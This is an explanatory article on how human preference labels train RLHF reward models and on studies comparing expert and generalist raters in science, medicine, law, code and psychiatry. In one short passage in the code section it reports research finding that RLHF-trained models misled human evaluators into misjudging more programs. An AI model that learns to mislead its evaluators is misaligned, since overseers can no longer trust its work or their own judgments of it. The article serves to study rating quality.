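# Raters whose competence varies by subject, and what that does to reward models

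## How human comparisons train a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on people's judgments of its answers. Someone reads a prompt and two candidate answers and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many thousands of these choices to score any answer. The language model then trains to write answers that score well. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes RLHF as the dominant method of its kind. Papers call the people who make these choices annotators, labelers, workers or teachers. Here, "rater" covers all of them, as well as a model that does the same job.

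Companies hire many raters as generalists and ask them to judge questions on any subject. Suppose one of them gets a question from a man who takes metoprolol, a drug for high blood pressure and angina, and wants to know whether he can stop now that his pulse is normal. Answer A is warm and well organized, explains how the drug works, and tells him he can stop today. Answer B, in two flat sentences, correctly tells him not to stop suddenly, because in people with heart disease that can bring on chest pain or a heart attack, and to ask his doctor how to taper off. The rater has no medical training, finds A more helpful, and chooses it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns of this kind of mistake, in which a labeler rewards confidence even though the answer is wrong.

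### From one click to a trained model

The rater's click is recorded as a comparison, which consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), which trained models to summarize Reddit posts, labelers also marked on a nine-point scale how sure they were. But according to Lambert in *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on RLHF, almost everyone now reduces such ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

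The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer engineers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. Write r_A for the score of answer A and r_B for the score of answer B. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns the two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring answer has an 88% chance if the gap is 2 points and a 98% chance if it is 4. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every answer's score changes nothing. Comparisons therefore cannot determine absolute scores, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, their survey of the method's statistics.

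Training adjusts the reward model until the picks in the data look as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the reward model has already learned the right answer to the metoprolol question from earlier data and scores B two points above A. If the rater had picked B, the loss would have been 0.13. The rater picked A, so the gap enters with a minus sign and the loss is 2.13. The slope of the loss determines how hard a label pushes the scores, and it is 0.12 for the correct label and 0.88 for the mistaken one. The mistaken label therefore pushes about seven times as hard as the correct one would have, because the model already favored the correct answer. A stronger response to surprising labels is desirable if the labels are good.

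A single misjudgment can enter the loss several times. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and the loss included every pair in the ranking. If a labeler ranked a fluent wrong answer first of nine, the loss counted it as the better answer in eight pairs.

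The last stage trains the language model itself. It writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm tries to maximize the average of

r(answer) − τ · log[π(answer) / π_ref(answer)]

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives to the answer, π_ref is the probability that it gave before this stage began, and τ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting point. The penalty is needed because the score only approximates what people want. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarizers against one reward model with penalties of different strengths. People liked the summaries better after a little optimization but less after more, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

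Raters' choices affect users only through what the reward model generalizes from them. If raters tend to choose the confident answer to medical questions, the reward model can learn to score confidence highly, and training can then favor confident answers about drugs that no rater was asked about. Ouyang and colleagues suspected a milder case of this in their own model. They had told labelers to reward humility, and the finished model sometimes hedged on simple questions with a fairly clear answer.

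Some pipelines don't use a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces the scores with log-ratios like the one above, which lets it train the language model on the comparisons in one step. A wrong label does the same kind of damage in DPO as it does when training a reward model.

Neither version of the loss has a term for who gave the label, so a cardiologist's pick on the metoprolol question counts the same as a generalist's. Liu and colleagues point out that this assumes all raters share one preference mechanism. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) find in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that the methods that followed DPO also treat comparisons uniformly. A pair that split five raters three to two typically affects training as much as a pair on which all five agreed.

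### What the labels leave out

Could a developer repair this afterwards, by working out which raters deserve trust? The usual data make that hard.

Many comparisons carry a single label. Ouyang and colleagues had one contractor label most of theirs, citing cost. Stiennon and colleagues did the same so they could collect as many comparisons as possible, even though they had measured the benefit of extra labels. On pairs that several people had judged, the most common answer among three raters matched the researchers' own choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for one rater. If only one generalist has judged the metoprolol pair, there is no second label to check that judgment against.

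Researchers outside the companies that collect preference data often cannot tell which labels came from the same person. Huang and colleagues report that many open preference datasets omit rater identities. Nvidia's HelpSteer2 has none, though MultiPref includes them. Lambert counts the HelpSteer series among the best examples of open human preference data with a documented method, so even careful releases can omit identities. He adds that contracts with data vendors often restrict publication. Without identities, a researcher can see that two labels conflict but cannot build a record for either rater.

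Agreement between raters does not establish their accuracy, though people often treat it as if it did. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and called this rate quite high given the complexity of the task. Suppose each comparison has a correct answer, every rater is right with the same probability p, and raters err independently. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting this to 0.73 gives p = 0.84 or p = 0.16, because raters who are wrong 84% of the time agree as often as raters who are right 84% of the time.

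Raters could plausibly be wrong 84% of the time on a particular kind of question, though not across all questions. The independence assumption also fails on such questions. If ten generalists all prefer the fluent but wrong answer about metoprolol, they agree perfectly, and more votes do not remove their shared error. Disagreement can also mislead, because a few unreliable raters lower the agreement rate even when a good method of combining labels would still recover the right answer. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) studied people labeling the senses of words and concluded in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that standard agreement measures are neither necessary nor sufficient for a high-quality dataset.

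Stiennon and colleagues reported labeler "accuracy," by which they meant agreement with the researchers. Labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. This measure is reasonable for summaries, since the team had defined a good summary by its own judgment. For answers about a heart drug, the same figure would show only that raters and AI researchers hold similar beliefs about pharmacology. Asking the same pool of raters to evaluate the finished model doesn't help either. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler and colleagues, 2019), called that practice "perilous" because it shows that the model fits those raters, not that the raters capture what matters.

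In an early study, Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out the raters who agreed least with others did not improve the reward model. This seems to suggest that differences in rater competence matter little, but the result is a poor guide to medicine or law because the study's posts left little room for expert knowledge to matter. The posts came only from forums that the general public can understand, and about two thirds of them concerned relationships.

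Ouyang and colleagues faced a much wider range of prompts. As a simple safeguard, they generally told labelers to skip items for which they lacked the expertise. This helps only when raters notice that they lack it, and the rater who found answer A convincing had no reason to skip the item.

### Two things called competence

Competence on the metoprolol question covers two abilities. One is getting facts right, such as whether it is dangerous to stop the drug suddenly, which a rater can look up. The other is applying a professional standard, or simply taste, to judge whether answer B should have been warmer, how much of the mechanism it should include, and how firmly it should send the man to his doctor. Cardiologists would have views on all of this, but might disagree with one another.

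Coyne makes a related distinction between labels used as evidence about facts and labels used as evidence about what a community prefers. For factual questions, a developer should choose raters for their expertise, and agreement among them is a reasonable but fallible sign that they are converging on the right answer. Raters who label preferences should represent the community or know its views well, and there is no reason to expect them to agree. Professional standards don't fit neatly into either category. A representative sample of the public is the wrong group to ask how a doctor should word a warning, but no reference book settles the question.

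*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. A rater who always reads the word in one of these senses will pass any test of consistency, but may not be measuring what the developer intended. If that rater's labels differ from an expert's, the cause may be unclear instructions rather than a lack of skill.

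A rater's choice between A and B does not separate the two abilities. According to Lambert, developers use preferences when there is no right answer, and can do without them for math problems or code with tests. But a question about a drug has a right answer, and it still ends up in the preference data because no program can fully check the reply. Coyne recommends splitting the judgment into separate dimensions and choosing raters for each. Ouyang and colleagues took a small step toward this by having labelers also record whether an output contained made-up information, but the reward model's loss used only the rankings.

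Reliability, the probability that a rater's label matches the correct or reference label, therefore means agreement with the truth when raters judge facts, but agreement with somebody's judgment when they apply standards, and one has to specify whose. Results about one do not carry over to the other, so facts and standards have separate sections below.

### One trust level or many

One way to allow for differences between raters is to give each of them a single reliability score. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) do this in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, although they name limited domain knowledge as one cause of unreliable labels. Liu and colleagues consider a single score restrictive, because the same person may be highly reliable on some types of prompt and much less so on others. For example, a programmer might be right on 95% of coding comparisons and 55% of medical ones. If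 the programmer judges equal numbers of each, the single score is 75%. A developer who relies on it will trust this rater too little on code and far too much on medical questions.

A pipeline can keep one trust level per rater, or one for each pairing of rater and subject. The second option describes people better but needs far more data about each of them. InstructGPT's developers had about 40 contractors and 33,000 prompts for the reward model. Spread evenly, that is some 800 prompts per rater, or about 40 per rater and subject if there are twenty subjects. In the summarization project, only 10 to 20% of a labeler's questions came from a pool that other labelers also judged. At that rate, only four to eight of the 40 could be used to check a rater's competence in a subject such as heart drugs.

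## Expert and generalist raters where answers can be checked

Keeping a separate trust level for each rater in each subject is worth the extra data only if raters' competence varies by subject. Science, mathematics, code, medicine and much of law are the natural places to check this, because someone can establish the right answer and count each rater's mistakes.

The ideal experiment would show experts and generalists the same pairs of answers in several subjects, then compare both groups' picks with independently established correct labels. The studies below each cover only part of this. In some, both groups judge the same answers, but nobody has established which answer is correct. Others treat the experts' verdict as the correct label, so they can't detect the experts' mistakes. Still others measure how well people answer questions, which isn't quite the same skill as judging someone else's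 answers.

### MultiPref's experts and crowd workers

MultiPref, a dataset that Miranda and colleagues released in 2024, contains 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. Two ordinary crowd workers and two screened domain experts judged each comparison. The 227 raters marked their overall preference on a five-point scale. They also compared the answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, according to *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026). *ResponseRank* (2025), which trained reward models on MultiPref, reports that the dataset also includes detailed information on the raters' expertise.

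*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) tested MultiPref's assumption that raters within a group don't differ from one another, and found that the two experts on a comparison disagreed 50.1% of the time. Because each group has only two votes, about half the comparisons have no expert majority. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 comparisons (28% of the total) on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers. The two groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these. They chose opposite winners on 9.2%, and in the remaining disagreements one group called a tie. Jha considers 9.2% a minimum because these are the easier comparisons.

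One reversal in eleven sounds like the price of hiring the wrong people, but equally skilled raters would produce reversals too. Suppose all four raters pick the better answer with the same probability p, err independently and never call a tie. Among comparisons where each pair agrees internally, the two pairs will name opposite winners in this fraction of cases:

2p²(1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²)²

For p = 0.82 the result is about 9%. The calculation is crude, since real comparisons vary in difficulty and allow ties, but it means the reversal rate alone is not evidence of a skill gap. Jha's second dataset, from a set of test conversations called MT-Bench, supports this. The benchmark's own authors and recruited experts judged the same answers. In the 246 cases where each group was unanimous, the two groups differed on 30.5% and picked opposite winners on 8.5%. These two skilled groups therefore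 disagreed about as often as experts and crowd workers did.

MultiPref's experts were not clearly more consistent than its crowd workers, either. Jha's counts imply that the two crowd workers agreed with each other in 55% of the cases where the two experts agreed.

Switching from expert to crowd labels also had little effect on averages. A model's win rate typically moved by about two percentage points, and the ranking of the six models stayed the same. Jha calculates that with ten models in the same range, at least two would probably have changed places. But a reward model learns from individual labels, so differences that cancel out in a ranking can still affect its training.

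Jha does not break the MultiPref results down by subject, so a large difference between the two groups in medicine could be obscured by a small one in everyday advice. The labels also record preferences, with no independent answer key to show which group was right when they differed. Huang and colleagues' reliability estimates for these raters don't solve either problem, because they are inferred from the labels themselves and each rater gets a single estimate for all subjects together. The estimates average 0.646, with most raters between 0.5 and 0.8, while someone guessing among the three possible labels would score about 0.33.

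### Science

The gap is much larger in GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that Rein and colleagues published in 2023. People who had or were pursuing a PhD in the subject wrote the questions, and other experts in the same field answered 65% of them correctly. Highly skilled people from other fields could use the web freely and spent more than half an hour per question on average, but they answered 34% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

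These figures come from questions with four short options, whereas a rater usually compares two full answers. As a rough conversion, if people either know the answer or guess, then the non-experts knew about 12% of the answers and the experts about 53%. Given one right and one wrong answer, the non-experts would pick the right one 56% of the time and the experts 77%. A rater who sees the reasoning behind both answers might do better, or worse if the wrong answer is well argued.

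GPQA rewarded question writers for questions that skilled outsiders would fail even with a search engine, so the gap between experts and outsiders would be smaller on the ordinary science questions people ask a chatbot. The result is still informative about the prompts for which developers most need good labels, and it shows that general intelligence and a browser are not always enough to find the right answer.

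### Medicine

Medical studies have often asked lay people about AI answers that physicians also assessed. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, now long obsolete, answer 150 questions from HealthTap, a site where registered doctors answer the public. Four physicians marked the accuracy of each answer as yes, maybe or no, and the researchers used these marks to class 56% of the answers as high in accuracy and the rest as low. They then showed 96 lay people ten answers each, drawn from 30 accurate AI answers, 30 inaccurate ones and 30 by doctors, without naming the source. Participants called the accurate AI answers valid 95% of the time, the inaccurate ones 87% and the doctors' answers 81%.

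Suppose one of these participants had to choose between an accurate and an inaccurate AI answer, picked whichever seemed valid, and tossed a coin if both or neither did. They would be right about 54% of the time, which is close to the figure for GPQA's non-experts, though this conversion is also rough. Participants might do better if they saw the answers side by side. An answer could also be classed as low-accuracy merely because most physicians said "maybe," so some of the 87% may be fair judgments of partly correct answers.

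Newer models make the raters' task harder in one respect, because their answers rarely contain flagrant errors. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, collected answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 to 30 posts on the Reddit forum r/AskDocs. Five physicians and ten lay people rated all 90 answers without knowing which model had written them. On a five-point scale, the physicians gave the three models 4.03, 3.65 and 3.49 for medical accuracy. The lay raters' trust scores followed the same order but differed little, at 3.98, 3.91 and 3.83.

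Lay raters could tell the models apart on other questions, but their ranking depended on what they were asked. They ranked Gemini first and ChatGPT last for how easy the answers were to understand, the reverse of the physicians' order for accuracy. They ranked ChatGPT first and Gemini last for giving clear steps to take, with wider gaps than the physicians had found for accuracy. A generalist would therefore tend to reward the least accurate of the three models if they took "better" to mean "easier to read", and the most accurate if they took it to mean "tells me what to do".

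Afolabi and colleagues also tested whether lay people put more trust in each model's more accurate answers. The correlation between lay trust and physicians' accuracy ratings was 0.03 for ChatGPT, 0.12 for Claude and 0.47 for Gemini, each based on only 30 answers. The reliability of the average ratings was also modest, at 0.49 for the physicians and 0.50 for the lay group, where 1 is perfect. Noise of that size would reduce even a perfect relationship to a correlation of about 0.5, so lay trust in Gemini's answers may have followed accuracy about as closely as this study could detect.

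In *But it sounded confident*, lay participants generally recognized accurate advice from a chatbot and often, though not always, spotted inaccurate advice. They were more likely to miss errors when the condition was ambiguous or seemed to carry little risk. The metoprolol question seems to carry little risk to a generalist, because a normal pulse is reassuring and only someone who knows about the drug sees a risk in stopping it.

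Physicians are an imperfect standard. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, physicians who knew which answers came from an AI rated them lower than doctors' answers, while another group who didn't know the source rated the two with no significant difference. Physicians also don't fully agree on what is correct. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged the correctness of answers to clinical questions, with a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.612, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

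### Law

The legal evidence is more limited, because the study that looks most relevant didn't check which advice was correct. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) compared advice from ChatGPT-4o and three UK lawyers on the same 18 cases in traffic, planning and property law. Fifty people who didn't know the source rated how confident they would feel acting on the advice, giving the model's 7.23 out of 9 and the lawyers' 6.74. In a second experiment, 78 new participants also rated the model's advice higher, 7.08 to 6.82. The difference was no longer significant among another fifty people who knew who had written what.

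In one case, a council had rejected a householder's plan for a colored metal fence and insisted on plain timber. The model advised complying with the council. The lawyer wrote that a fence within the height rules needs no planning permission, whatever its material or color, except in special cases such as conservation areas and listed buildings. A person following the model's advice might give up a legal right. No lawyers rated the two sets of advice, so the experiments show which source lay people favored but not how often they favored the worse answer.

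*LexPilot* (2026) compared eight law majors with eight other undergraduates on a different task. Participants read each real civil case for two minutes, then described it from memory to a legal assistant. The law majors included 86.6% of the details that experts considered essential to the dispute, and the others included 68.1%. Someone who doesn't know which facts decide a case will probably also struggle to notice when an answer overlooks them, but *LexPilot* did not test this.

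### Code and mathematics

Programs and many mathematical answers are the easiest to check by machine, but the human evidence doesn't compare experts with generalists. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports on ten computer science and electronics students who had ten minutes per program and could run tests. They misjudged 31% of programs from a model before RLHF and 46% after it. These students all had relevant training. People who can't read code might do worse, but they could hardly do much worse than 46% unless they were systematically misled.

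*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that built reward models from data curated by people and language models, reports practical experience, not an experiment. Its team, some of whom took part in the labeling, found language models more efficient and reliable than human annotators on math and coding problems. They observed that annotators may lack expertise in some types of problem, and that non-experts can't easily decide some comparisons. People labeling alone got worse results than people working with a language model, particularly on tasks with objective answers. This suggests that generalists fall short in mathematics and code, but it doesn't show how much worse they are than mathematicians or professional programmers.

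### Missing knowledge, little time and persuasive style

A generalist can choose the wrong answer because they lack knowledge, because they rush, or because the wrong answer reads better. The remedy depends on the cause. More time helps a hurried rater, for example, but may not help one who lacks the background to see a mistake.

GPQA is the clearest case of missing knowledge, since its non-experts had time, tools and plenty of general ability. In *LexPilot*, both groups had two minutes with each case and wrote descriptions of similar length, so the law majors' advantage probably also came from knowing what to look for. Someone with a medical degree can still be a generalist on some medical questions. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians whose expertise lay outside reading X-rays gained considerably from correct, annotated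 advice.

Time also matters on tasks that need no special knowledge. Wen and colleagues gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of some 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words. Even before the model had any RLHF training, these raters were wrong 41% to 43% of the time, measured against labels from other readers who had no time limit. The raters never repeated the task without the limit, so the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. But each question had only two possible answers, so they did only somewhat better than guessing on a task that any careful reader could do.

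The effect of style on ratings is less clear. A systematic review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, reports that AI answers to patients tend to be longer than physicians' answers and that patients often appreciate the extra detail. But lay people do not seem to reward length alone. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, the answers did not differ significantly in length, measured reading ease or emotional tone, and participants still rated inaccurate AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers. In the legal experiments, the model's advice was shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words against 170, and harder to read by a standard readability measure. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality, but they did not test this.

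Self-reported ease of understanding fits the medical results better. Shekar and colleagues' participants found both kinds of AI answer easier to understand than the doctors' answers, by about half a point on a five-point scale. This may be why the inaccurate AI answers did so well against the doctors' answers. It can't explain why participants so rarely rejected the inaccurate AI answers, because they said they understood those about as well as the accurate ones, and they needed some medical knowledge to reject them.

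The role of confidence is also uncertain. *But it sounded confident* compared confident and tentative phrasings of a chatbot's advice and found that the phrasing had limited effect. Participants generally rated the chatbot as confident either way, so the experiment provides little evidence about answers that readers perceive as hesitant, such as one with an explicit warning that it might be wrong.

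Patients and physicians may also judge answers by different criteria. In *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026), a study of AI advice on type 2 diabetes, patients tended to trust answers whose language seemed helpful and responsive, while physicians looked for clinical accuracy and safety warnings. The two groups did not rate the same outputs, so the study is better evidence about their criteria than about their skill. But experts don't necessarily apply the stricter criteria when choosing between two answers. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared 26,804 blinded pairwise choices by clinicians with clinicians' separate scores for accuracy and harmlessness, and its subtitle describes pairwise preference as "a poor proxy for clinical safety." If clinicians often chose answers for reasons other than accuracy, hiring them would solve only part of the problem.

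### Whether tools or reference answers close the gap

GPQA is evidence against relying on web search for the hardest questions. Raters need background knowledge to know which term to search for and which of several conflicting pages to believe. Search may be enough for easier questions, such as the one about metoprolol, if the rater thinks to check.

A trustworthy reference answer helps much more. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the authors graded a model's answers to questions about statutes using the official answers and the relevant legal documents. They reached a kappa of 0.88 and attributed it to these materials, which made grading feasible without specialized legal expertise. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), two lawyers who graded legal reasoning against a detailed list of issues reached 0.87 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure.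 By contrast, three legal experts who scored exam answers from 0 to 10 in *LEXam* (2025), after only brief instructions, reached a weighted kappa of 0.49. The tasks and scales differ too much for a strict comparison, but the materials raters had seem to have affected their agreement at least as much as their qualifications did.

This still requires experts, but instead of judging each pair of answers, they write references that generalists can apply many times. The approach suits questions with a settled answer, and only works for prompts that already have a reference.

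Giving raters an AI assistant is a quicker way to help them, but it can also mislead them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions first alone and then with a language model's advice, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Advice with a supporting citation influenced them more, whether it was right or wrong. When the physicians were wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 77% of the time with a citation and 34% without one. When the model was wrong, they resisted its advice 35% of the time with a citation and 92% without one. The physicians were working in their own profession, so generalists, who have less knowledge to check a citation against, might well be easier to sway toward both right and wrong answers.

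For a reward model, the pattern of the remaining mistakes matters as well as their number. If all raters consult the same assistant, they will tend to accept the same wrong answers instead of making different mistakes. Labels could become more accurate on average while the remaining errors become harder to detect.

The table collects the main figures, but its rows can't be used to rank the subjects because some measure agreement and others accuracy. GPQA and *LexPilot* compare people with and without training most directly, but neither asked anyone to judge AI answers. In medicine, Shekar and colleagues and Afolabi and colleagues compare lay judgments with physicians' but lack an independent answer key. None of these studies in law, code or mathematics had professionals and generalists choose between the same answers and then checked both groups' choices for correctness.

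| Subject and task | Experts | Generalists | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed prompts, choosing an answer | Two experts agree 50% of the time | Two crowd workers agree 55% of the time where the experts agree | 2026 | Jha |
| Science, answering hard questions | 65% correct | 34% correct | 2023 | GPQA |
| Medicine, judging AI answers | Physicians set the standard | About 54% correct, converted from validity ratings | 2024 | Shekar and colleagues |
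| Law, recalling essential facts | 86.6% of details | 68.1% of details | 2026 | *LexPilot* |
| Law, scoring exam answers | Weighted kappa 0.49 | No figure | 2025 | *LEXam* |
| Law, grading with the official answer | No figure | Kappa 0.88 | 2026 | *Beyond Case Law* |
| Code, judging programs | Students: 69% correct before RLHF, 54% after | No figure | 2024 | Wen and colleagues |
| Mathematics, judging solutions | No figure | No figure | – | – |

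## Expert and generalist raters where experts disagree

Chatbots also get many questions with no right answer, such as how to reply to someone in distress, whether a business idea is original, or which of two paragraphs is better written. Two equally qualified people can disagree about these without either making a mistake, so a rater's reliability depends on whose label is used as the reference.

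### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health problems. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each wrote 90 of the replies. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes going over the scales together and discussing practice ratings. Each then rated every reply alone, from 1 to 5 on eight factors such as correctness, empathy and potential harm, without knowing which model wrote it.

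The three psychiatrists agreed very little. Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the replies rather than from differences between raters or noise. Values below 0.40 are commonly considered poor, and those for the eight factors ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the range only to 0.223–0.556. The lowest figures were for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", meaning how clearly a reply states the AI's limits. Krippendorff's alpha for this factor was −0.203, which indicates less agreement than expected by chance.

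In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists explained what they had looked for. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone and was lenient with replies that could not. Psychiatrist B wanted the person to go on and seek help, and counted a safe but cold reply as a failure because the reader might close the chat and never try again. Psychiatrist C stressed cultural context and gave the lowest scores overall. C gave high boundary scores only to replies that told users outright that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Few replies did, and C gave 92% of all replies a 2 on boundaries. A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy, and gave boundary scores of 3 to 5.

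Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists hold coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, and that an average of their scores represents none of them. This is convincing for boundaries. A developer who wants the chatbot to identify itself in every reply should follow C, and one who finds that unnecessary should follow A. The average of A's 4 and C's 2 is 3, which matches neither policy.

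However, both coefficients probably overstate the problem for reward models, because they count a difference in strictness as disagreement. If A gives two replies 5 and 4, and C gives them 3 and 2, none of the scores match. But both psychiatrists prefer the first reply, and a comparison records only that preference. The study collected no comparisons, so it doesn't show how often the psychiatrists would have picked different replies. They probably would have sometimes, because they differed in more than strictness. The correlation between scores for empathy and boundaries was 0.90 for B but only 0.40 for A.

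The psychiatrists disagreed slightly more when the stakes were higher. Their ratings deviated by an average of 0.60 points on replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.46 on replies about ADHD, a statistically significant difference.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that longer training or discussion would fix this. They argue that discussion could make the raters conform without changing their minds, and that it assumes there is a correct answer. As psychiatrist B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." But a developer can get consistent labels without psychiatrists agreeing on what is right. A written rule, such as "the reply must say that it comes from an AI", would probably have removed most of the disagreement about boundaries. The developer would then choose the policy, and the psychiatrists would only check whether replies followed it.

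### Professional work and research reports

Psychiatry might be unusual, and the study had only three raters. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of work tasks, covers 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. People from the relevant occupation compared unlabeled work by AI models and human professionals, taking over an hour per comparison on average. Two graders of the same work agreed 70.8% of the time, with half credit when only one of them called a tie. Choosing at random between win and loss would have given 50%, and choosing at random among win, loss and tie would have given 56%.

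That is close to the 73% agreement among the contractors who labeled data for InstructGPT. The tasks and scoring differ too much to conclude that professional experience adds nothing. But besides correctness, the professionals were judging structure, style and format, on which experienced people evidently can still disagree.

Computer scientists judging research reports disagreed more often. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) examined ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark in which a language model grades long, cited answers to computer science questions. Five experts, four of them with PhDs, ranked reports from six systems, three at a time. Two experts gave the same verdict on a pair of reports 55% of the time. This count is stricter than GDPval's because it gives no credit when only one expert calls a tie. Hwang and colleagues state that half credit in those cases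 would raise the figure to 82.9%. But half credit on all the remaining 45% would raise it to only 77.5%, so they must have calculated it some other way.

Agreement also depends on how different the answers are. When Hwang and colleagues looked only at the systems that experts had ranked first and last, agreement rose to 73%. GDPval's graders likewise agreed most about the least capable models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. Raters may therefore disagree more as competing models become closer in quality, even if the raters are no less competent.

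Hwang and colleagues also tested whether it matters how well an expert knows the exact topic. In one condition, four experts picked existing questions in or near their own field. In the other, all five experts wrote questions on topics they knew intimately. The model judge's overall score matched the experts' preferences on 39 of 60 pairs (65%) in the first condition and 43 of 75 (57%) in the second. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge resembles a near-expert more than a deep expert, but the evidence is thin because chance could easily produce that difference.

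A follow-up gives better evidence that deep expertise changes judgments. Experts reviewed 151 cases where they had disagreed with the model judge about a passage's relevance. Deep experts and near-experts stood by their own answers about equally often, 15% to 17% of the time. Near-experts were more likely to switch to the judge's answer, while deep experts were more likely to call the difference subjective.

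Hwang and colleagues recommend deep experts for criteria that depend on detailed knowledge of a topic, and near-experts for checking a model judge meant to stand in for general users. They consider overall preferences good enough for ranking whole systems, but recommend separate ratings for assessing individual criteria. One reason is that experts weighed the criteria differently. One expert's preferences most closely followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another put more weight on whether the cited sources supported the claims. The study had no lay raters, so its results don't establish whether ordinary users could replace near-experts.

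### Telling disagreement from error

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Raters preferred different answers on 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, excluding cases with only ties or slight preferences. The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and noted every feature that could explain the split. The table lists the main ones, and the percentages add up to more than 100 because a disagreement can have several causes.

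| Possible cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous prompt | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one answer describes the server and the other acts as one | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A list or headings for comparing two kinds of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
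| Technical depth | A harder or easier explanation of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Both answers reject a prejudiced question, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | A false claim about an algorithm, which some raters may miss | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and not from raters' mistakes. The table only partly supports this, because they inferred the causes from the text without asking the raters. If one answer is much longer, length is always a possible explanation, even when a rater skimmed both answers and clicked at random. The list has no category for carelessness because the answers don't show whether a rater was careless.

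Asking a rater to score the same content more than once can reveal inconsistency that a single score can't. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such repeats in PRISM, a dataset of rated AI conversations. One person gave the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly reply, scores of 10, 50 and 100, which the researchers take as a sign that the rater had no real preference. Another person gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scores of 87 and 54, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive. Of 44 such inconsistencies, the researchers grouped 25 with the first example and 14 with the second. They attributed only four to measurement problems, such as a rater not reading carefully.

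Experts also change their own scores over time. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts who scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity, innovativeness and market size. When experts rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, though none had moved by more than one point. That figure could be three scores out of eight, so the exact rate is uncertain. Still, experts who don't always repeat their own scores can't be expected to match each other's perfectly. Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists rated each reply only once, so some of their disagreement may be this kind of inconsistency.

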